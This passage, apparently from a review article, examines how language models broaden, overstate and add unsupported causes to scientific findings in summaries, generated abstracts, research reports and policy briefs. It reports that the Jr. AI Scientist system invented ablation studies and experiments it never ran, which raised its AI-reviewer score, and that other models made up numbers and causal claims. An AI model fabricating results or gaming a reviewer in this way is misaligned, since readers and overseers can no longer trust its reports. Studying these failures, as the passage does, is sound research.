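The experts also set an unusually high standard. They know the field and write for doctors who want to know exactly which patients a result applies to, while the prompts didn't tell the models to write as experts or for doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers and marketing departments have stronger reasons to hype a finding and may well generalise more. The comparison therefore shows that these models did worse than careful specialists, but not that they did worse than the average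 person who writes about science.

### Asking for accuracy

The researchers tried three prompts. The first simply asked for a summary. The second told the model to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had improved answers in earlier research. The third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

The second prompt made no significant difference overall. The third made generalised summaries more likely than the simple prompt did, with an odds ratio of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect varied widely between models. On the medical abstracts, the number of generalised summaries rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek and from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

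Peters and Chin-Yee speculatively compare the models to people who, on being told not to think of a pink elephant, immediately think of one. There are simpler possible explanations. For example, a request for accuracy might lead a model to write in the authoritative present tense of a textbook. The study tested only one wording of the request, so it can't show whether the demand for accuracy or something else in the prompt caused the change. Still, in early 2025, a user could not assume that asking for accuracy would produce a more restrained summary. Models released since then may respond differently.

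Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, had a larger effect in the other direction. At 0, the model nearly always picks the word it rates as most probable. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. If half of a model's summaries were generalised at 0.7, about 19% would be generalised at 0. Many chat websites don't let users change the temperature, so this remedy is mainly for people who write software.

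### Why models might do this

Peters and Chin-Yee offer several explanations for why models broaden claims, but test none of them. Scientists often generalise beyond their samples, so models may have learned to do the same from the papers in their training data. Developers also train models on human ratings, and raters may prefer answers that sound confident and general over ones full of qualifications. Finally, training a model on new tasks can damage skills it learned earlier.

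The trend across model generations fits the second explanation reasonably well. On the medical abstracts with the simple prompt, the number of generalised summaries rose from 51 for Llama 2 70B to 89 for Llama 3.3 70B. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 50 for GPT-4 Turbo and 65 for ChatGPT-4o. It rose even for the Claude models, from 19 for Claude 2 to 31 and then 40. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, with 41. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that OpenAI had released it only as a research preview, perhaps before the ratings had taken full effect, but a single model is weak evidence for that. Temperature may also have differed between generations, because they reached most of the newer models through chat websites, where it is unknown, and ran the older ones at a fixed 0.7.

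Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad claims at temperature 0, when a model uses its most probable wording. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that human ratings trained models to prefer broad claims, because that preference should show most clearly there. Perhaps the most probable wording was often the narrow wording of the source, and the randomness at higher temperatures led to broader claims.

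### How readers take a generic

How much broadened claims matter depends partly on whether readers notice the wording. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion had three versions: a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), one in the past tense, and one with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely the finding applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to follow it up. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions in 50 separate chats each.

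On average, participants and models together rated past-tense sentences 0.36 points lower than generics on a five-point scale of how widely they applied, and hedged sentences 0.30 points lower. These differences are modest, but they came from changing a word or two in a single sentence.

The reader's background mattered about as much. Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than lay people did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. Experts in other fields did not differ significantly from lay people, so familiarity with the subject probably matters more than an advanced degree. A psychologist who writes "parental warmth is protective" may therefore expect readers to infer limits that they don't.

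ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated generics as applying more widely than anyone else did. Their ratings were 0.25 and 0.53 points higher than lay people's, respectively, and they rated generics 1.05 and 0.69 points higher for credibility. The researchers think this could help explain why models write so many generics, but they tested ratings, not summaries.

They also asked which of four wordings would best report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic, which many called overconfident. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, on the grounds that it was "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use". DeepSeek-V3.1 did not share this preference and, like most of the human participants, favored "this study suggests", choosing it in 56% of its answers.

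### Would the past tense fix it?

Peters and Chin-Yee propose, as one remedy, that developers add a hidden instruction to every request telling the model to report results in the past tense. They did not test this. It would almost certainly lower the scores, because the scores largely track tense, but lower scores are a weak reason to expect better summaries. "Dulaglutide was an effective and safe treatment for youths with type 2 diabetes" would count as restricted even though it leaves out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

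The later survey gives another reason for doubt, because the past tense had less effect on lay readers, who need the cue more than psychologists do. When a sentence changed from a generic to the past tense, psychologists lowered their ratings of how widely it applied by 0.49 points more than lay people did. The past tense doesn't harm credibility, since participants found past-tense sentences very slightly more believable than generics. But a writer who wants lay readers to know that a drug was tested for only 26 weeks should state the duration explicitly.

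The advice to use Claude or older models is now outdated. Newer models have since replaced the ten it was based on, and even the Claude models were generalising more with each version.

### Models released since March 2025

No published study appears to have repeated this experiment on newer models. Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's article as the source text, and the models did not reliably produce the same kinds of generalisation. Grawitch calls this an anecdote. The article was also a poor test case, because its abstract already states a conclusion in the present tense ("our results indicate a strong bias") and so leaves less to broaden.

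In the closest large test, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) gave seven systems a harder task, searching for sources and writing long research reports with citations. Language models then gathered evidence for and against each main conclusion from the report's cited sources. An LLM judge scored the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5, with 3 or more meaning that it was materially stronger or broader than the evidence.

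Across four sets of research questions, 23% to 32% of conclusions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol reached that level. The range was 45% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates aren't comparable with those for abstracts, because a report can overstate a conclusion by ignoring a second source that contradicts the first, which can't happen when there is only one source. Still, OpenAI's models had lower rates than Claude, so the 2025 advice to pick Claude may not carry over.

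One reason systems overstate claims may be that they don't read what they cite. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. But reading more sources is not enough to prevent overstatement, since Gemini drew on far more documents than the OpenAI systems and overstated the most.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested a third task, asking models whether anyone had already studied a research question. The models, including GPT-6-Astra, overstated what related papers had established. They identified most of these overstatements when they checked the papers' full texts in a separate step, much as some models could identify spin when asked.

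## What happens when a model writes the conclusion itself?

To test whether a model can draw its own conclusions, researchers can remove the conclusion from an abstract and ask the model to write one from the background, methods and results. The model then has to decide what the results show, which it doesn't have to do when summarising. A scientist sets much the same task by pasting a results section into a chatbot and asking for a draft abstract.

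If the model overstates the results the same way the authors did, that still counts as an error the model introduced, because its source text didn't include their conclusion.

### Predicting what the authors concluded

In *MedConclusion*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this task. They collected 5.7 million PubMed abstracts with labelled sections from 2000 to 2025, removed the conclusions, and gave a random sample of 30,000 to 15 models. They asked the models to write the "most plausible" conclusion for each abstract, using only the information provided and adding no claims that the abstract doesn't support.

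Those instructions can conflict. If the authors of a trial were likely to overstate their results, the most plausible conclusion is an overstated one.

An LLM judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, compared each generated conclusion with the authors' own and scored five qualities from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4 scored highest on all five. Its average ratings were 73 for similarity of meaning and 85 for non-contradiction, where 100 means the two conclusions don't contradict each other at all. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, averaged 71 and 80, which suggests that the benchmark doesn't distinguish well between strong and weaker models.

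GPT-5.4's conclusions were also long, averaging 2.19 times as many words as the authors', and every other model wrote more than the authors did. A longer conclusion isn't necessarily wrong, but it has more room for error. In several of the ten GPT-5.4 conclusions printed in the paper, the first sentence or two restate the results and the last one goes beyond them. When Li and colleagues specified the length and asked for the abstract's style, similarity fell slightly, to 71, and non-contradiction to 82.

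They also tried asking for a summary of the same sections instead of a conclusion, and tried replacing the judge with Gemini 3 Flash.

| GPT-5.4's score | Conclusion prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini as judge | Summary prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini as judge | Conclusion prompt, Gemini 3 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | 73 | 72 | 84 |
| Non-contradiction | 85 | 84 | 98 |
| Numeric consistency | 88 | 66 | 98 |

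The summaries were almost as close in meaning to the authors' conclusions, but numeric consistency dropped by 22 points, probably because summaries quote figures that authors often leave out of their conclusions. Li and colleagues point out that lower agreement with the authors doesn't make a summary unsupported. The score was misleading for one of the printed conclusions, about killing bacterial spores in a sauce with an electric current. GPT-5.4 mentioned heating at 105°C for 60 seconds, as the source text does. The authors' conclusion doesn't give those figures, and the judge scored numeric consistency at 12.

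When Gemini 3 Flash rescored the same conclusions from three models, including its own, their scores rose by about 10 to 13 points. GPT-5.4 contradicted the authors a fair amount according to one judge but hardly at all according to the other. The ranking was more stable, with GPT-5.4 still first.

### Agreement with the authors

The judge received only the two conclusions, without the methods or results, so it could assess whether the model's conclusion matched the authors' but not whether either was correct.

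The breast cancer trial makes a simple test case, though nobody has run it. Its authors concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as comparator B, which their results did not establish. Suppose that two models see only the results:

- The first writes that treatment A was at least as effective as comparator B. This matches the authors almost word for word, so it should score close to 100 for both similarity and non-contradiction.
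- The second writes that the trial did not show a difference and did not establish that treatment A is no worse. This is what the results support, but it contradicts the authors, so a judge that follows its instructions should mark it down.

How much this distorts the scores depends on how often the authors overstated their results, which nobody has measured for these abstracts. Overstatement is probably not rare, since more than half of the abstracts in the 2006 sample of non-significant trials had spin in their conclusions.

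One of the printed examples comes close to the first case. A study of 1,915 people who had survived the first stage of a cardiac arrest found no significant difference in six-month survival between weight groups (47% for normal weight, 52% for overweight and 51% for obese patients). The authors concluded that body mass index "may have no direct influence" on survival. GPT-5.4, which was not shown their conclusion, wrote that excess weight "does not adversely affect prognosis". Both the authors and the model treated a non-significant difference as evidence of no effect, but the model did so more firmly. The judge gave the model's conclusion 88 for similarity and 94 for non-contradiction.

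A model's conclusion can also score high when it includes claims that the researchers never made. In another study, researchers measured air pollution and blood pressure in 88 outdoor workers over four weeks. They reported an association between higher exposure to fine particles and higher blood pressure among workers with hypertension or diabetes. GPT-5.4 was instructed to add no unsupported claims, but it took the results as evidence that breathing in such particles over the long term "contributes to elevated blood pressure". An association observed over four weeks doesn't establish a cause or a long-term effect. The conclusion still scored 88 for similarity and 98 for non-contradiction.

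A review of 14 walnut trials found higher levels of two hormones, leptin and adiponectin, and no change in blood sugar. GPT-5.4 added that walnuts "may contribute to obesity and cardiometabolic management", although the abstract includes no results on weight or heart disease. Its scores were 88 and 96.

These ten examples show that such errors happen, but they are too few to show how often. The judge's scores also look rather coarse, since all five examples from high-scoring fields got exactly 88 for similarity and all five from low-scoring fields got exactly 62. Li and colleagues may have chosen examples with matching scores, or the judge may use only a few values on the 100-point scale.

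The models may also have had more help than the set-up suggests. Li and colleagues left in the sauce abstract's separate section on the study's significance. That section lists better "microbiological quality" as a benefit, and GPT-5.4's conclusion recommends the method on much the same grounds. The original abstracts are also public, so some models may have been trained on the missing conclusions. Either kind of help would bring a model's conclusion closer to the original, whether or not the original was right.

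A better check would compare each claim with the results. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) partly does this by splitting a generated conclusion into single facts and having an LLM judge check each one against the abstract and plain-language summary of a Cochrane review, a type of systematic review. A correct detail that the review's authors left out of their conclusion can count as supported. But the reference text still includes the authors' conclusions, so a claim they overstated would pass.

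### Similar wording and similar topics

Other researchers have compared generated and human abstracts as pieces of writing. Bagdasarov and Alves (2026), in *Beyond Lemmas and Syntax*, gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 the full texts of computational linguistics papers from the mid-1950s to 2022 and asked for abstracts. They then compared these with the authors' abstracts on three measures:

- **Surprisal** is how unexpected a word is in its context. If a language model gives the word a probability of 1 in 8, its surprisal is 3 bits, because 8 is 2 to the power of 3. Text with low surprisal is usually easier to read.
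- **Uniform information density** is how evenly a text spreads that surprisal, so that no stretch is much harder to process than the rest.
- **Topic modelling** uses software to group texts by subject.

The human and generated abstracts differed significantly in surprisal and in how evenly they spread it. Llama's abstracts seemed the easiest to process. In their topics, the models resembled one another more than they resembled the human authors, although Llama came closest to the humans. *Like a Human?*, an earlier paper by Bagdasarov and Alves on vocabulary and sentence structure, found that software could tell human from generated texts more than 90% of the time.

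None of these measures tests whether the paper's results support its abstract. "The method improved accuracy" and "the method did not improve accuracy" have the same topic and nearly the same words. An abstract can also report the findings correctly in different words from the authors'. So Llama's conclusions aren't more trustworthy than GPT-4o's just because its abstracts are close to the human ones.

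In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025), professional graders found generated abstracts acceptable overall. General quality ratings like this also don't establish whether the claims are supported, because a well-written abstract can still claim too much.

### When experts check the conclusions

In a few studies, people checked abstracts that models had written from full papers. Writing these abstracts is easier than MedConclusion's task in one respect, because the model can read the authors' interpretation of their results in the paper's discussion.

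Hsu, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism, quality, and correctness of AI-generated vs. human-written abstracts*, used ChatPDF, a tool based on ChatGPT, to write abstracts for 30 psychiatric papers. Five experts judged 30% of the generated conclusions to be wrong. Yet when the experts rated abstracts with labelled sections, without knowing who had written them, they scored the generated ones about as highly as the originals and could identify the human-written ones only 40% of the time.

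*Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* (Cheng, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) tested the same tool on 30 basic research papers from *Nature*, *Genome Biology* and *Biological Psychiatry*. Eight experts read the full papers and found wrong conclusions in 3 of the 30 generated abstracts (10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%). The difference from Hsu and colleagues' 30% could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected basic research to be harder for the tool, and in other ways it was. The experts rated the generated abstracts 4.7 out of 10 for quality on average, against 8.1 for the originals.

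The generated abstracts also gave more space to conclusions and less to results than the authors' abstracts did. In the *Biological Psychiatry* format, ChatPDF wrote 72 words of conclusions and 59 of results, while the authors wrote 41 and 85. The gap was wider in the *Genome Biology* format, where ChatPDF wrote 93 and 66 words and the authors wrote 35 and 136. Long conclusions therefore also occur with models other than GPT-5.4 and prompts other than MedConclusion's. In these abstracts, they also took space from the numbers that readers would need to check them.

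A larger study of clinical trials found the same imbalance. In *Can ChatGPT assist authors with abstract writing in medical journals?*, Hwang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write abstracts from 62 full trial reports in leading journals. Assessors who didn't know the source of each abstract scored it on an 18-item version of the CONSORT checklist for trial abstracts, counting an item only if the abstract reported it adequately and accurately.

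| Abstracts that adequately reported | Authors | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| Results for the primary outcome | 95% | 45% | 19% |
| Size and precision of the effect | 94% | 42% | 16% |
| Harms | 66% | 15% | 13% |

All 62 of GPT-3.5's abstracts had an acceptable conclusion, but only 28 adequately reported the result behind it. Readers of the other 34 had to take the conclusion on trust. Assessors nevertheless chose GPT-3.5's version as the most readable for 28 of the 45 trials with complete ratings, perhaps because it had fewer numbers.

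Hwang and colleagues also found 0.03 false statements per abstract for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is misleading because nearly all of its errors come from four abstracts that described an unrelated study and that the assessors marked wrong on every item. In three other abstracts, GPT-4 confused primary and secondary outcomes, which is less dramatic but more worrying because it can produce spin.

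The studies measured different things in different papers, so the 100% for conclusions and the 30% for wrong ones don't necessarily conflict. Hwang and colleagues checked whether the conclusion reflected the main text, so a claim that the trial's authors had overstated could pass. Cheng and colleagues don't say what counted as "wrong", which could cover anything from a misunderstood mechanism to an exaggerated effect. All three studies used early versions of ChatGPT or tools based on it. No published study appears to have used human coders to look for unsupported conclusions in abstracts that 2025 or 2026 models wrote from full papers.

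### Systems that write the whole paper

Some systems also produce the results that the abstract describes. Jr. AI Scientist, from the University of Tokyo, starts with a published machine-learning paper and its code, proposes an improvement, runs experiments and writes a new paper. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*. They built it around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Sonnet 4. They generated 18 papers from three starting papers, selected one for each starting paper, and compared the drafts with the code and results.

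At least two of the three drafts reported findings that weren't evident from their figures. Despite instructions not to make up experiments, at least two described auxiliary experiments that the system had never run. These appeared in secondary analyses, where human reviewers are less likely to notice them than in the main results. The selected drafts were probably better than average. For one starting paper, Miyai and colleagues passed over drafts with higher scores from an AI reviewer because those drafts contained more false numbers and claims.

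During development, when an AI reviewer criticised a draft for having too few ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes, the system often invented some, and its review score went up. Explicitly banning invented data was not enough. Giving the system a detailed, well-organised summary of the experiments it had run helped more, though some fabrication remained.

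The system's instructions may have contributed to the overstatement. One prompt called for a check of the draft against the results, including for biased readings of the plots. But for improving each section, the same prompt called for ways to make claims more compelling "instead of flagging claims as overstated". Another prompt excluded any section on limitations. We therefore can't tell from the drafts how much Claude would have overstated under more neutral instructions.

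The scoring method also affects how serious these errors look. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which compares AI-written papers with the originals, treats overly strong generalisations as minor errors.

A draft can also report its experiments accurately and still claim too much. Jr. AI Scientist revises its code for up to 50 rounds until a version beats the original method. With that many attempts, one may win by luck, and Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the successes may not carry over to other data. AI reviewers also criticized earlier versions of the papers for reporting single runs with no estimate of chance variation. In one of those papers, the main accuracy measure rose only from 0.913 to 0.919.

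Sometimes the experiment itself was invalid. One task was to distinguish images of familiar categories from images of unfamiliar ones. The test code processed the two kinds in separate batches, and the system often wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using the rest of its batch. These methods could therefore separate the two kinds by using information about the batch rather than the image alone. An abstract reporting the resulting improvement would be making a false claim, even though it matched the paper and the logged results.

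Peer review doesn't reliably show whether a model's conclusions are supported either. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report submitting three papers by a similar system, The AI Scientist, to a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One of the papers, which reported a negative result, scored above the acceptance threshold. The researchers still list incorrect implementations, experimental errors and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures.

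## Do generated texts add causes and recommendations that the findings do not support?

Published examples show that generated texts sometimes add causes and recommendations that the findings do not support, but the available figures don't measure how often. Researchers have counted changes of tense and asked experts whether a recommendation seems relevant and practical. Neither method tests whether the evidence supports each step from the finding to the advice.

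### The steps from a finding to a recommendation

In the earlier example, people who take a supplement have fewer heart attacks. If an abstract concludes that doctors should recommend the supplement, that advice depends on six claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Step | The claim in this example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association | People who take the supplement have fewer heart attacks. | A comparison of people who take it with people who don't, including the uncertainty |
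| Cause | Taking it prevents heart attacks. | Random assignment, or a design that rules out other explanations, such as healthier people being more likely to take it |
| Size of effect | It prevents enough heart attacks to matter. | An estimate in absolute terms, such as heart attacks avoided per 1,000 people each year |
| Benefits against harms and costs | The gain is worth the side effects and the price. | Measurements of all three, and a judgement about how to weigh them |
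| Fit to the people concerned | It would work for this doctor's patients. | Participants who resemble those patients, or evidence that the effect varies little between groups |
| Action | Recommending it is better than the alternatives. | A comparison with other options, including doing nothing |

Every claim after the first row is about what would happen if somebody acted on the finding. A causal gap can occur at any step that the text leaves out or the evidence does not support.

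A 250-word abstract can't spell out all six steps. Leaving one out isn't always a mistake, because readers can supply some steps themselves and the full paper may cover others. The omission is a problem when the full paper has no evidence for the missing step.

A good randomised trial usually covers association, cause and size of effect. The later steps towards a recommendation take extra work. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) shows this with data from a trial that gave some entrepreneurs a grant of 6,000 Indian rupees. A policymaker could offer the grant to everybody, to nobody, or only to the people most likely to benefit. Opocher used 60% of the data to work out a targeting rule and the other 40% to compare the three options. The rule selected entrepreneurs who were over 29.5 years old and ranked highly by their community.

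Estimated average profits were 4,197 rupees if nobody received the grant, 5,218 with targeting and 5,490 if everybody received it. Targeting cost a quarter as much as giving everybody the grant, so Opocher concludes that it preserves most of the gain at a much lower cost.

The cost difference is clear, but the effect of targeting on profits is uncertain. Profits under targeting were 271 rupees lower than under the universal grant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,240 lower to 697 higher, so targeting could give up a large part of the gain. Opocher also points out that the results don't show what would happen with a different intervention or in a different population, such as African entrepreneurs. The recommendation therefore applies only to the same grant and similar people, even with a randomised trial and a known price.

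### Two summaries that skip steps

Peters and Chin-Yee compared generated summaries with the original abstracts and published a random selection of the changes they found. In two of these changes, a model added a step.

A study of women who had had diabetes during pregnancy found that each additional "optimal modifiable factor" "was associated with" a lower chance of developing type 2 diabetes later. ChatGPT-4o instead wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes".

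Peters and Chin-Yee classified this as a change from the past to the present tense. But changing only the tense would have given "is associated with a lower risk", whereas "lowers" also makes the claim causal. As with the supplement, other differences between the women, such as income or medical care, could explain some of the association. ChatGPT-4o also changed "factor" to "choice", which brings the sentence closer to advice. The causal claim may well be true, and other research may support it, but it does not appear in the sentence that the model was summarising.

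The other example is about a procedure for people who may lose a leg because of poor blood flow and who cannot have the usual operations. Doctors use a catheter to redirect blood from an artery into a deep vein, which carries it to the foot. The authors concluded that the procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek wrote that it "is a safe and effective treatment option" with "significant benefits in amputation-free survival and limb salvage".

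Calling a procedure "effective" means that patients did better than they would have without it, and showing that requires a comparison with similar patients who didn't have it. A doctor can perform a procedure successfully without helping the patient, and even if most patients kept their leg, some of them might have kept it anyway. DeepSeek also introduced the claim with "The study concluded that", so a reader would take it for the paper's own conclusion.

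Peters and Chin-Yee classified the vein example as advice, although DeepSeek never wrote that doctors should do anything. They put a much smaller change in the same category. Researchers studying heart patients had written that their results supported the use of the Mediterranean diet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that doctors should consider it as a "preferred dietary approach". The original already gave the advice, so Claude's main addition was "preferred", which implies a comparison with other diets.

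A summary can turn a finding into a broader present-tense claim without adding a cause. In a study of patients having a hip or knee replaced, the authors wrote that aspirin "resulted in" more blood clots than enoxaparin, another drug that prevents clotting. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing them. The summary is broader, but the authors' claim was already causal.

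The large counts in this study can't be converted into a rate of causal gaps because the categories depend on tense and phrasing, and each includes both summaries that add a step and summaries that don't. Peters and Chin-Yee also give no breakdown by category for the newer models, which wrote both the diabetes summary and the vein summary.

### A scale of claim strength

A more direct way to look for added causes is to grade the wording. *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies* (Wang and Yu, 2025) describes a four-level scale for this. The sentences in the last column are illustrations.

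| Level | Typical wording | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| None | No causal or correlational claim | "Many of the women had healthy habits." |
| Correlational | "associated with", "linked with", "predictor" | "Healthy habits were associated with a lower risk of diabetes." |
| Conditional causal | "may", "might", "appear to", "probably" | "Healthy habits may lower the risk of diabetes." |
| Causal | "lead to", "increase", "contribute to", "effective in" | "Healthy habits lower the risk of diabetes." |

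On this scale, "healthy habits can lower the risk" is a causal claim, even though many writers use "can" as a hedge.

ChatGPT-4o's diabetes summary turns a correlational conclusion into a causal one, a rise of two levels on the scale. DeepSeek's vein summary rises from the bottom of the scale to the top because it replaces a conclusion about whether doctors could perform the procedure safely with a claim that the procedure works.

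Human authors often use causal wording too. Wang and Yu studied the abstracts of observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to people without assigning treatments. Of 104,508 abstracts with a labelled conclusion, they kept the 81,132 whose conclusions made a causal or correlational claim. Of these, 31.0% contained at least one causal sentence, or about 24% of the original set.

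The figure covers only firm causal claims. Wang and Yu combined the two middle levels because earlier research found that general readers struggle to tell them apart, so "may lower the risk" counts the same as "was associated with a lower risk". They also left out conclusions that contained only recommendations, descriptions or plans for future work. The sample would therefore exclude an abstract that went straight from a finding to "doctors should recommend the supplement", without a sentence about cause or correlation, even though it has a causal gap.

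### When an observational study can support a cause

Some researchers, and journals such as *JAMA*, think authors should use causal language only for randomised trials. Others argue that a carefully designed observational study can support a causal claim. Because of this disagreement, we can't conclude that 31% of these abstracts overstate their results.

Card and Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage, which Opocher cites as an example of research that informs policy, shows how a study can support a causal claim without random assignment. They compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with restaurants in neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not. A national recession, for instance, would have affected both states, so it couldn't easily explain a difference in how employment changed. The comparison still assumes that employment in the two states would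 otherwise have followed a similar path, which readers can dispute.

Wang and Yu found that causal wording varies with study design, though they did not assess how strong the evidence was in each study. After adjusting for topic, journal and other differences, the odds of a causal claim were about 28% lower in cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at one time and so often can't show whether the supposed cause came before the effect. The odds were about 11% higher in follow-up studies, which track people over time. These percentages are converted from the published regression coefficients.

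Causal wording also varied with factors that have little to do with evidence. By the same conversion, the odds of causal wording were about 1.8 times as high for teams based in Italy as for teams based in the United States. Authors who had published more observational studies used causal language less, as did larger teams. Habit and local convention therefore seem to explain some of the causal claims, although the researchers could not adjust for the quality of each study.

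For the same reason, 31% is a poor target for a language model, because a model could use causal language in 31% of its conclusions and still use it where the findings don't support it.

### Detecting a stronger claim automatically

To grade so many abstracts, Wang and Yu trained a small language model on 3,061 sentences that people had labelled. With the two middle levels combined, the model reached a macro-F1 score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each level. A level's F1 score combines the share of sentences assigned to that level that belong there with the share of sentences belonging there that the model found. Wang and Yu note that their specially trained model still had advantages over ChatGPT models in two earlier comparisons.

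Detecting exaggeration is harder because the software has to compare two texts. Wright (2022) assembled 663 pairs of sentences for the doctoral thesis *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*. Each pair gives the main finding of a health study, with one sentence from the abstract and one from the press release. Experts had already rated the strength of both claims, and a pair counted as an exaggeration if the press release's claim was rated stronger than the abstract's.

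By that rule, 144 of the press releases (22%) exaggerated the claim, 113 (17%) weakened it and 406 (61%) kept it at the same strength. People who rewrite research therefore change claim strength in both directions, and checking only for exaggeration will miss nearly half of the changes.

Wright tried two methods:

- **Comparing the sentences directly.** The model saw both sentences and decided whether the press release exaggerated, matched or weakened the claim. The best macro-F1 was 47.35 out of 100.
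- **Grading each sentence separately.** The model assigned a level to each sentence, and a simple rule compared the two levels. The best score was 61.11.

The grading method had the advantage of 4,500 labelled training sentences. With only 200 labelled sentences and 100 labelled pairs, it still scored 57.44, so the extra data doesn't explain the whole difference between the methods.

Even 61.11 is well below Wang and Yu's 89 on the same 100-point scale. Wright's grading is harder because it keeps the middle levels separate and can require grades for two sentences. A model that grades 80% of sentences correctly, with independent mistakes, will get both sentences in a pair right only 64% of the time.

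Wright's models are very small by current standards, so these scores are mostly of historical interest. A better model would still be limited by the definition of exaggeration, which covers only the strength of the main claim. A press release could extend the claim to a broader population or add advice and still count as matching the abstract. The definition also uses the abstract as the standard, so errors that the press release repeats from the abstract don't count as exaggeration.

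### Policy briefs written from scientific papers

Recommendations matter most in texts for people who make decisions, such as policy briefs, which are short articles that explain a study's findings and their implications to policymakers. Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025), in *Sci2Pol*, collected 85 scientific papers, mostly on energy, climate and health, whose authors had also published a brief. They tested how well 13 models could write such a brief from the full paper. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since replaced.

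An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each brief from 0 to 100. Its instructions were to penalise numbers and causal links it could not trace to the paper, and to reward concrete recommendations tied to evidence. Average scores for a whole brief ranged from 59 for Llama 3.1 8B to 90 for Grok 3. Two people who did the same task for three of the papers averaged 93 and 95.

These scores also cover tone, readability and missing content, so they don't show how many briefs contained an invented cause. Wu and colleagues give examples instead, reporting that models made up numbers and causal statements and that the models' recommendations tended to be vague and weakly supported by evidence.

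Wu and colleagues' main example of invention involves a paper about technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Its authors found that these could become a trillion-dollar business once the world reaches net-zero emissions. In an unregulated carbon market, the companies' owners would make windfall profits, which could greatly increase inequality. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, turned these findings into a list of policies. Wu and colleagues say four of the policies do not appear in the paper, but a brief by the paper's own authors suggests this is only partly right.

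| Policy in Qwen3-8B's brief | In the authors' own brief |
|---|---|
| Public or cooperative ownership of the technologies | Not mentioned |
| Progressive income taxes to replace carbon taxes after net zero | Not mentioned |
| International credits or subsidies for low-income countries | Partly: transfers to the Global South could offset some of the inequality |
| Caps on profits | Yes, with a warning that they could lead to too much or too little carbon removal |

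Profit caps are clearly not invented, and international subsidies are at least close to something the authors discussed. Only public ownership and the tax change look like additions, and even those might appear in the full paper, since a brief omits most of a paper.

The finding that private owners would make large profits is not enough to support public ownership, whoever suggested it. Qwen3-8B would also have had to show that public ownership would reduce inequality, by how much, and whether it would slow down carbon removal. The authors addressed that kind of trade-off for profit caps. They also wrote that the priority for now is to fund the technologies until they mature, because the inequality problem mostly arises later. Qwen3-8B left that out, so a policymaker could conclude that ownership and taxes need attention first.

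GPT-4o wrote a brief on a paper that compared three ways of reducing oil extraction in California: a carbon tax, an excise tax, and setbacks, which are minimum distances between oil wells and places such as homes. In it, GPT-4o said policymakers "must consider" combining such measures with strategies to reduce demand for oil. The idea is sensible, but the paper's findings don't support it because, as Wu and colleagues point out, demand was outside the scope of the study.

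### When advice is vague

Wu and colleagues illustrate vague advice with a brief by Gemma 3 12B about fossil fuel subsidies. The original paper found that more than 90% of attempts to remove these subsidies fail. It advised governments to concentrate on the most damaging fuels, especially coal, and to reduce demand for subsidised fuel through efficiency rules, public transport and electric vehicles. Gemma's brief advised policymakers to "reconsider their approaches" and build public support. Wu and colleagues complain that this advice doesn't specify who should do what, or when.

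This criticism is a little unfair, because Gemma's text did include efficiency standards, public transport and electric vehicles. Its omission of coal and of the failure rate, which is the reason for the advice, seems more serious. It also recommended floating fuel prices, which follow the market, as an example of a durable reform, although the authors warned in their brief that price reforms are fragile. The paper may treat floating prices as an exception, but Gemma's readers couldn't tell why this reform should last when others don't.

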